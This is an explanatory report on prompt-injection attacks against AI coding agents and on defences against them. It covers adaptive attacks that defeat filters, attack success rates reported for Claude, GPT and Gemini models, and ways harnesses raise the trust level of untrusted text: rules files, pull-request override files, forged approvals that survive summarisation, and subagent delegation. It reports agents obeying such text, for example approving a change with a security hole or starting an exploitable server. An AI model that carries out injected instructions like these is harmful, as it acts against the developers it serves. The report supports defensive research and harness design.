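These rates come from attackers with generous resources. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power, and they fed the filters' confidence scores back to the search. They say they tested whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure the effort required. A rate of 95 percent therefore means that a search with many tries eventually succeeded on nearly every test case, and a stranger's first injection would succeed much less often.

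An attacker who plants text in a library's documentation usually can't watch the agents that read it, but can install the same coding agent and practise on it, which provides much of the same feedback. None of the twelve defenses seems able to guarantee protection, though several may still stop careless attackers. The paper takes this view of filters, which it calls useful but limited.

Some secondary accounts of the paper are unreliable. The survey by Maloyan and Namiot gives PIGuard's rate as 89 percent and Model Armor's as 78 percent, and its table includes two systems that are not among the twelve. The survey is also inconsistent about its own scope, listing 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction.

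### Why a fixed test overstates security

In tests of Spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from about 1 percent to more than 95 percent, on the same benchmark and against the same defence, when the attacker adapted.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for gaps like this. Designers often build or train a defence using known attacks, and public collections of attacks are small, so the defence can fit the collection without stopping anything else. Real injections will also probably look unlike anything in the collection. An overfitted system is still partly useful in most of machine learning, but in security, attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar cases.

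Research on image recognition went through the same cycle about a decade ago. Training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection, and models became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* also works this way, with an attacker that revises each message against the model being trained. Even so, this training may protect only against the kinds of attack that the attacker can find.

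Adaptive tests can overstate an attack's success because an automated attacker optimises whatever the scoring program measures. The attacker trained against StruQ learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their reported successes by hand. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a defence is sound, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

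### Coding editors in 2025

None of the twelve defences was tested on a coding agent. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) shows how vulnerable coding agents were at about the same time. Its framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 injections covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article by the same team, explains the procedure. The framework put a poisoned rules file into one of five real codebases, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it executed. The team tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maloyan and Namiot report attack success rates ranging from 41 to 84 percent, and the original paper confirms the upper figure.

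The injections were fixed, so an attacker could reach these rates without adapting, but a rules file is an especially good place for an injection because the agent expects to find instructions there. Limiting which commands the editor could run didn't fully solve the problem, because the injected text could make the agent write the malicious command into the project's code instead. The models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as a baseline.

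### Current models from Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test designed for coding. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

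Those figures are for the model alone. Anthropic repeated the test with probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The success rate fell to 0.18 percent of attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios.

The previous model, Opus 4.8, did far worse. Without probes, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded with extended thinking and 17.44 percent without it. Without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5 is clearly a large improvement, but the comparison may exaggerate it, because Anthropic had the attacker optimise its methods on earlier models and then used the result on newer ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, the attacks were tuned to it and not to Opus 5. An attacker that optimised its methods on Opus 5 would probably succeed more than 0.56 percent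 of the time.

Small differences between these rates mean little. When Anthropic added probes to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance variation between runs.

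Rates from different system cards are even harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. The much higher attack success rates for Opus 4.8 a few months later more likely reflect a harder test than a weaker model.

A good result in coding also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in the coding test, but much less robust when Anthropic tested the models in a web browser without additional safeguards. With ten attempts per scenario, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 3.70 percent against Opus 5. Both tests matter to a developer whose coding agent also operates a browser.

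Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, from September, says the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This problem also affects injection tests, because a model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be in real use.

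### OpenAI, Google and the public competitions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. The first used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of GPT-Red's queries, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. But OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so Astra's training included attacks of this kind.

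The second test, from Gray Swan, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol, roughly a threefold improvement. The two tests' measures aren't equivalent, but the smaller improvement here suggests that some of the gain against GPT-Red is specific to GPT-Red.

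Anthropic used an earlier, smaller edition of the same benchmark, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 had a 2.0 percent chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, a tenth of Sol's 20.0 percent on the same set. Opus 5's result isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5 percent, which comes from the larger set. That set seems harder, since Sol's rate rose to 27.0 percent on it.

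| Model and test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | On earlier models | Off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | On earlier models | Probes on | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks | 15 | No, fixed set | Off | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
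| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | Rate per query | Automated attacker, also used in training | Not stated | 0.21% of queries |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | 15 | No, fixed set | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

Google's figures are older and come from an email assistant. SecurityWeek reports a test with an attack called TAP, which generates injections, discards the weak ones and refines the rest until one works. TAP needs no knowledge of the model's internals. It succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. Those models are well behind Google's current ones, so the rates are weak evidence about Gemini today.

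The method in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* is stricter than most in one respect, because the attacker doesn't know which conversation the injection will appear in. The same text therefore has to extract private information from many different conversations. Someone who poisons a README is in a similar position, since developers will open it while working on many different tasks.

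The competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark is the largest independent test. Gray Swan designed it with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026). They could adapt their attacks freely, and they succeeded against every model.

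That last result shows that no model resisted every attempt, but failure rates per attempt are much more useful for comparing models. The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, so even a model that failed only once in 2,000 attempts would have failed about ten times.

### From one attempt to many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5 in the coding test, *p* is 0.0056 and *n* is 200:

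```
1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 = 1 − 0.9944^200 ≈ 1 − 0.33 = 0.67
```

If each attempt had an independent chance of about one in 180, Shade would have succeeded within 200 attempts in about two-thirds of the scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but it succeeded in 13. Other tests show the same gap, including earlier results for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

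| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate here mainly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If half of the 40 scenarios were impossible to attack and attempts on the rest succeeded 1.12 percent of the time, the average would still be 0.56 percent. But after 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 89 percent of the vulnerable half, which is only 45 percent of the total. Attempts also tend to resemble each other, so when one injection fails, a reworded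 copy will often fail for the same reason.

Early success rates can understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. In the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel, the first attempts all failed. Midway through training a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. The success rate over the first hundred attempts would have been almost no indication that the attack would later work. However, real attackers risk discovery with each attempt, as Anthropic points out, and a maintainer who notices one planted instruction may remove the rest.

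Attackers can also spread their attempts across many developers. An injection planted in a popular library's documentation is one attempt on every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.18 percent chance of obeying, the rate for Opus 5 with probes, the attacker can expect about 18 successes. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but it assumes that 0.18 percent, measured on 40 test scenarios, is close to the rate for that page and those agents.

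## When untrusted text is given a trusted label

Most of the injections in those tests reached the model as files, web pages or other tool output. If the harness instead puts untrusted text in a user message or the system prompt, even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will treat that text as coming from the developer or the vendor.

### What twelve harnesses put in the context

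In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. They call it context privilege escalation. In one form, text moves from a lower-ranked role to a higher one, such as from tool output to the system prompt. In the other, text moves to a place where it lasts longer, so an instruction from one session reaches every later session in the project, or every project on the machine.

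The analysis tool CoRA uses a language model to read a harness's source code and list its context sources, meaning anything whose contents the harness adds to the context. CoRA then plants a random string in each source, runs the harness and looks for the string in the request to the model, which shows the role the text received. The list contained 463 sources. CoRA set aside 161, mostly because an attacker could not put arbitrary text in them, and failed to build a working test for 20. It confirmed that text from the other 282 entered the context: 183 in the system role, 60 in the user role, 30 as tool output and 9 as the model's own earlier messages.

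The paper describes all 282 sources as vulnerable, but the test shows only that text in a source reaches the model. Of those sources, 97 are in configuration files, which a stranger usually can't edit directly.

A second test provides better evidence. It checks whether text can get from one source into another that has a higher role or wider reach. CoRA found 1,761 such pairs of sources. For each pair, it planted an instruction in the first source telling the agent to copy a harmless request into the second. It then deleted the original instruction and restarted the agent on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied request reached the model's context in 1,315 pairs, and the model obeyed it in 1,034 (59 percent of all pairs). In Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model obeyed it in 31 of 51 pairs.

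A model might refuse more often if the copied request were harmful. The researchers also didn't test the same request in a lower role, so the results show how high a role text can reach but not how much influence it gains by reaching it.

### Rules files loaded as configuration

A harness recognises a rules file by its name and location, neither of which shows who wrote it. Li, Cui and colleagues found that the role the harness then assigns to the file depends on the vendor.

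| Text | User role | System role |
|---|---|---|
| Project rules file | Claude Code, Codex | Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono, Qwen Code |
| Skill name and description | Claude Code, Qwen Code | Most of the others |

Gemini CLI normally put its rules file in the system role, but it put files loaded mid-session in the user role. *When Context Gets Root*, which examined a later version, lists the rules file at user level. A project that supports several agents may therefore give the same sentence different authority in each, and its maintainers would have to read each harness's source code or intercept its requests to find out which role it uses.

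Giving rules files a high trust rank makes sense in a team's own repository, but it becomes a problem when the agent opens someone else's folder. Claude Code looks for rules files in any directory whose files it reads, including one it has just unpacked from a download. Even if the agent opened the folder only to read documentation, a rules file there enters the context as a user message.

Attackers can also inject instructions through pull requests, in which outsiders propose changes to a project. Codex supports an override file that replaces the project's normal rules file. Li, Cui and colleagues set up Codex as an automatic reviewer and submitted a change that contained both a serious security hole and an override file limiting what the reviewer should inspect. Codex followed the override file in the change it was reviewing, reported no problems and approved the change. When the researchers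 submitted the same code without the override file, Codex found the hole and asked for a correction.

Contributors control some text that no one would think of as instructions, including file names and commit messages (the short notes attached to their changes). Claude Code added the five most recent commit messages to its system-level context at startup. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline added lists of file names in the user role.

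### What a user agrees to when installing a skill

Users install a skill because they want the agent to follow its instructions, so the skill needs some authority. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the authority a user means to give with the authority the skill receives. Let *D* be the set of actions the skill declares and *A* the set of all actions available to the agent, including writing files, using the network and starting programs. The user reads the description, and perhaps the current version of the instructions, and agrees to *D*, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*. The difference, *A* \ *D*, is authority the user never considered.

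This approval never expires, so it applies to every later session. It covers deleting files as well as reading them. It is also tied to the skill's name rather than a particular version, so it still applies if the publisher later changes the instructions.

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack using a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the skill's script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. The script's source code never entered the context, so the model could not inspect it and refuse to run it.

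The specification's optional field for listing a skill's tools doesn't close the gap, because the specification doesn't require harnesses to enforce it. Claude Code uses the field when deciding whether to authorise a tool, but Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't use it. A user who installs a skill because its tool list is short may therefore be relying on a limit that their harness doesn't enforce.

*A* is an upper bound, since a sandbox or the harness's permission rules can stop some of the actions in it. Li, Wu and colleagues also overstate how uniformly skills are treated when they say that skills have the standing of the system prompt. The roles in the table above vary, and *When Context Gets Root* reports that a skill's full instructions arrive at user level when the agent invokes it. Anthropic's explanation puts skill descriptions in Claude Code's system prompt, but in the measurement they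 appeared in the user role.

Giving every skill the same role would still not separate good skills from bad ones. Methods such as StruQ keep instructions apart from data, but a user who adds a malicious skill puts it among the instructions.

### Summaries that lose the source

When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined nine coding harnesses and found two ways of preparing the history for the summarising model. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue send it as separate messages, each with its role in a field that the text can't alter. Pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands paste it into one string and mark each speaker with an ordinary text label. Text in a file that imitates the user's label can then pass for something the user typed.

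In the earlier example of the developer with the failing test, the passage in the library's documentation could imitate a message in which the developer approves sending the configuration file. The summarising model has to record what the user asked for, so it would list the approval among the developer's instructions. The harness would then discard the original page and add the summary to the new context as a user message. Nothing in that context would show that the approval came from the documentation.

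On the five harnesses that paste the history together, forged approvals appeared in the summary as the user's own words in 87 to 100 percent of trials. This happened in no trials on the other four. The attack works best when the summariser is accurate, so a better model won't fix it. Dabirsiaghi added a warning about injections to the summarising prompt, but it stopped only 13 to 25 percent of them.

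A false approval in a summary doesn't always lead to an action. In live sessions with Pi, which has no approval prompts, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time, and never in otherwise identical sessions without the forged line. In staged tests with a full context, the rate was 20 to 40 percent.

Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security vendor, and most of the tests ran the harnesses' real summarising prompts and code, rather than the whole products, on invented conversations. The contrast between the two groups is still convincing, because the code explains it. The forged text often survived in the summaries of Codex and Continue too. Those summaries attributed it to a document, but the attribution is only a phrase that the summarising model generated.

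### Text passed to a subagent

Many harnesses let the main agent hand part of a job to a subagent, a second model run with a fresh context. The harness delivers the main agent's task description to the subagent as a user message. *When Context Gets Root* shows how an attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in a README to delegate a step. The main agent copies the step into the task description, and the subagent receives the README's words as though the developer had typed them.

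The researchers tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six harnesses with no approval step. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal and compared delegation with three existing kinds of injection that stay in the tool output.

| Harness | Goals reached by ordinary injection | Goals reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
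| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

In one case, Codex read a request to start a server, inspected the program, saw that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused. When a subagent received the same request through delegation, it started the server.

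The paper attributes the difference to the change of role, but the subagent also starts without the main agent's history, so it hasn't seen the suspicious README or inspected the program. The paper reports no test that separates the two effects, such as sending the same bare task to a fresh subagent as tool output. The distinction hardly matters to a developer choosing a harness, but it affects how to fix the problem, because a correct label might not restore all of the main agent's caution.

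Stored text can also return with a more trusted label. Some harnesses let the agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, then later send the saved text back as a user message. All 13 attacks succeeded on each of the four such routes tested in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Like the subagent, automatic reviewers that approve actions in the user's place can mistake a relabelled request for the user's consent.

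Agents don't always obey text that has a trusted label. The researchers also got malicious subagent definitions installed, which put the attacker's text in a subagent's system prompt. When that text stated the harmful step openly, Claude Code refused all 13 goals, while OpenCode carried out all 13. When the text referred to a script that contained the harmful step, every harness eventually ran the script.

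### Keeping the source attached

*When Context Gets Root* defines escalation with two quantities. *P*(*c*) is the level at which a piece of text *c* first enters the agent, and *P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) is the level the harness gives it in a later context. Escalation occurs when *P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) > *P*(*c*), so a safe harness would maintain

```
P_har(c) ≤ P(c)    every time it builds a context
```

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes the first label is correct. If the harness loads a stranger's rules file as a user message, the file starts at user level and never rises, so it satisfies the condition. The first label must reflect who could have written the text. The harness must then store the label outside the text, keep it through every summary, delegated task and saved file, and raise it only when the user decides to, not because the text claims a higher level.

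Summaries are the easiest place to start. A harness can keep each message's role in a separate field or neutralise fake labels before it joins the messages. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that compares everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed, and marks anything that doesn't match as unattributed. It caught 77 percent of the forged approvals and wrongly marked 2 percent of legitimate content.

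Delegation is harder because the main agent writes a new text that mixes the developer's request with text it has read. The cautious rule is to give the new text the lowest trust label of anything in the main agent's context. But like the rule David C relays about dropping privileges, this would soon leave subagents unable to do their work. A harness could instead pass on the developer's request word for word at user level and give the main agent's additions a lower label. The subagent would then have to judge which additions serve the request.

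Li, Wu and colleagues recommend treating messages between agents as user-level text, which ranks below the system-level standing they say skills have. User level is still too high, because the delegation attacks succeeded there. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes tracking the source of the text a model writes into its tool calls, so that an instruction can be traced even after it is paraphrased. Its designers have not deployed the scheme or measured how much useful work it would block. Formal rules for combining labels have the same problem.

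The harness can require the user's consent before the agent edits its own rules, memory or configuration files. The user then has to approve even legitimate updates to the agent's notes. A sandbox isn't always a substitute, since even with the sandbox on, Gemini CLI's built-in memory tool could write to a file that affects every project. An agent reviewing a proposed change could also take its rules from the main branch rather than from the change itself, but legitimate new rules would then apply only after someone merges them.

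Narrower permissions would require skill authors to list what each skill needs, and tying approval to one version of a skill would mean asking the user to approve it again after updates. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change is large enough, but a single line can make a skill malicious.

Vendors have adopted parts of this. The four harnesses that keep roles separate when summarising already did so when Dabirsiaghi tested them. Ten of the 12 harnesses that Li, Cui and colleagues studied could change their own configuration when the user had turned off approvals, while Claude Code and Aider still asked first. The researchers reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk, though the paper doesn't specify what changed. The researchers also ask vendors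 to publish a "context manifest", a list of every source a harness loads, with each source's role and reach.

*Context Privilege Escalation*, a post on a blog about Codex, reports that version 0.150.0, from 26 August 2026, stops a project from supplying its own instructions until the user has marked it as trusted. This should help a developer who opens an unfamiliar repository, but it may do little for a maintainer who reviews a stranger's pull request, because the maintainer has usually trusted the project already. None of the changes described in any detail alters the label on delegated text.

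## Enforcing trust labels in software outside the model

A model may follow untrusted text even when the text is correctly labelled in its context. The harness can instead keep the labels itself and refuse any tool call that untrusted text could have shaped. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for this approach. An operating system runs programs without trusting them and checks each request they make for a protected file or device. The paper proposes treating the model the same way, by placing a reference monitor (software that permits or rejects each action according to a policy) between the model and everything it can affect. This check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help an attacker.

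### Labels and the rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives every piece of text two labels. The integrity label is untrusted (U) if an attacker could have written the text, and trusted (T) otherwise. The confidentiality label records who may read the text, and in the simplest version is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A page of library documentation is (U, L), and a password file that the developer wrote is (T, H).

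When an agent combines two texts, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this operation:

```
T ⊔ U = U
L ⊔ H = H
(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)
```

A summary of untrusted documentation and a secret password file is both untrusted and secret. An organisation can also use lists of permitted readers as labels. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read text made from both.

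The context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it, and the model's next tool call gets the same label. This rule is deliberately pessimistic because a language model mixes all its input together. The harness can't determine which sentence led to a call, so it must treat every sentence as a possible cause.

Before a call runs, the harness applies two tests:

- **Integrity.** A consequential action may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
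- **Confidentiality.** A call that sends data somewhere may run only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data.

The confidentiality test alone would not stop an injection from making the agent delete files, since deleting files reveals nothing. If only the integrity test applied, the agent could send out a secret as long as it had read no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues assume the user intended any such disclosure.

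These tests control only the data the agent passes on directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about a secret that influenced the choice. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

### The failing test, with labels

Suppose the project in the earlier example is open source, the team trusts its own code, and the configuration file with the database password exists only on the developer's machine.

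| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The harness adds the developer's request | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The agent runs the tests and reads the error | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The agent opens the library's documentation | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| The agent reads the configuration file | (T, H) | (U, H) |
| The agent proposes sending the file to an outside address | | The harness refuses the call |

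The final call fails both tests. The context is untrusted, and strangers could read a secret at the destination.

But once the agent has opened the documentation, every later consequential action fails the integrity test, including the edit that would repair the code, even if the page is harmless. The table is also lenient in treating test output as trusted, since a dependency can influence that output. Under the stricter division that Bouras and colleagues use, the context would become untrusted as soon as the tests ran, and a harness that counted edits as consequential would block nearly every repair.

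### Hiding untrusted text from the model

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system from Microsoft, avoids some of this by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model puts the variable's name in the message and the harness fills in the text. The emails didn't influence the choice of tool or recipient, so a policy can allow the call even though the message body is untrusted.

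When a task requires the agent to understand the hidden text, the main model can ask a second, quarantined model about it. Because the second model has no tools, an injection can corrupt its answer but can't make it act. The answer goes into another variable, with a label that reflects the text it came from. The main model may also open a variable, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

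FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer, for example to yes or no. Such an answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the main model read it and still take consequential actions. In the running example, the main model could ask whether the library's function accepts an empty list. Whoever wrote the page could make the answer wrong but couldn't use it to request a file.

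Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES, so far only for Python. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public GitHub project, and one report contains an instruction to post a file of secrets as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks the context as private, and the harness then blocks public comments. The harness also blocks the file-writing tool once the agent has read the report. Developers can make these blocks final or have them trigger an approval prompt.

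By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, which is safe if a developer forgets a label. But it also treats unlabelled output as public, so the confidentiality test will not protect secrets that a tool returns unless the tool has an explicit label.

### How much work the checks block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office work, using GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 were possible because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside it. With checks, no injection succeeded against either agent. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but this matters less than it did for trained models because the checks don't depend on an attack's wording.

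However, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack in the test could arrive in text labelled as trusted. Real deployments have no list of the attacks they will face, and the mislabelled summaries and delegated tasks described in the previous section would pass these checks.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

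| Agent | Email and files | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, which strongly supports the objection that one untrusted text can spoil a whole session. FIDES regained 8 percentage points. With GPT-4o, its utility was still 34 points below the unprotected agent's, though the paper describes its loss of utility as modest.

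A better model reduces this loss. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Current models would probably do better than o1, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

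Many of those forbidden tasks require the agent to read something before it can know what to do next. They made up 5 percent of the email and file tasks but about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what a coding agent does with a README. In debugging, almost every step depends on what the agent has just read. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so the size of the loss for a coding agent is unknown, but it is probably larger than for office work.

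### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the main model entirely. The main model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, in what *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a restricted subset of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, and a second model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. For the failing test, an invented program might begin like this:

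```
log    = run_tests()
name   = reader("Which function does the error point to?", log)
page   = open_docs(name)
advice = reader("How should this function be called?", page)
```

An injection in the documentation can change the value of `advice`, but it can't add a line to the program. The interpreter records where each value came from, and `advice` inherits the sources of `page`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' sources against a policy. A policy could, for example, let an email tool use an address from the user's request but not one from a web page. A sandbox can't make this distinction, so if it permits email at all, an injection can use email to send out secrets.

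The main model's context never becomes untrusted, but the model has to plan before it has seen anything. The next line of the program above should repair the code, and the model has to write that line without seeing the code or the error. If it had the second model write the repair, the repair would come partly from untrusted text, and the interpreter would have to either reject it or let whoever wrote that text influence the source code.

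Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. This presumably means that it completed 77 percent of them under its guarantee, not that the other 23 percent were open to attack. Their survey is a second-hand source and misreports some other results, so the figure is a weak basis for ranking CaMeL above FIDES. According to Bouras and colleagues, CaMeL was tested on web and email agents but not on coding work.

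Using Python also weakens the guarantee somewhat. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to determine in advance how information will flow through a program. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

### Ways of restoring trust

Microsoft lists the spread of untrusted labels as a current limitation of its version. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. The company is considering labels that apply to single messages or weaken when the harness summarises the history. Weakening labels during summarising would be risky, given how often Dabirsiaghi's forged approvals survived it.

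A more promising idea is to label a response based only on the text the model needed to produce it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response. The harness then regenerates the response from those messages alone and gives it their label. If the model could produce the same repair from the developer's request and the team's own code, the library's documentation would no longer make the edit untrusted. The edit would remain untrusted if the repair depended on the documentation.

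The harness could also run a document through an injection detector and mark it as trusted if it passes. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. The warning is more serious because Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat every such filter they tried. If a malicious document got past the detector, the harness would label it trusted and then allow the attacker's instructions to lead to any action.

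Restricted answers are safer. A yes or no will rarely be enough to fix a bug, but a choice from a fixed list could be useful. If the quarantined model picks which of a project's 40 files to open next, it passes on fewer than six bits. An attacker could send the agent to the wrong file but couldn't give it a new task. The researchers left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so we can't tell from those results how much work such answers would restore.

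Passing hidden text straight into an edit is much riskier for code than for email, because a computer runs a source file, while the recipient of an email only reads the body. The fake notice about a signing key works entirely through the content of an ordinary edit, so a policy that required a trusted file path but accepted untrusted content would not stop the attack.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

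CapScope, the harness that Bouras and colleagues designed for coding agents, controls the agent's permissions instead of labeling text. It sets those permissions before the agent reads any file's contents, and nothing the agent reads later can change them.

1. A separate model call sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
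2. Ordinary code in the harness checks this prediction and turns it into a list of capabilities. The harness stores the list outside the context, where the model can't read or change it.
3. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests capabilities for the subagent. The harness grants only those that fall within the limits set at the start.
4. Before each tool call, the harness looks through the calling agent's own list and refuses the call if no capability covers it.

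A capability is a pair Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a condition that the call's arguments must meet. For example, one might allow writing to any path inside `src/`. The harness resolves shortcuts and links in the path before checking the condition, so a path that only appears to be inside the folder can't lead outside it. It also splits a compound shell command and checks every part, so permission to run the test program doesn't extend to a second command attached to it.

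In the running example, the harness would block the agent from sending the configuration file, as long as the initial prediction included no command for contacting outside addresses. The fake notice about the signing key is harder to stop because some part of the agent must be able to edit source files. CapScope gives that permission only to the subagent that makes the repair. The subagent that runs the tests reads the notice but can't write to any file.

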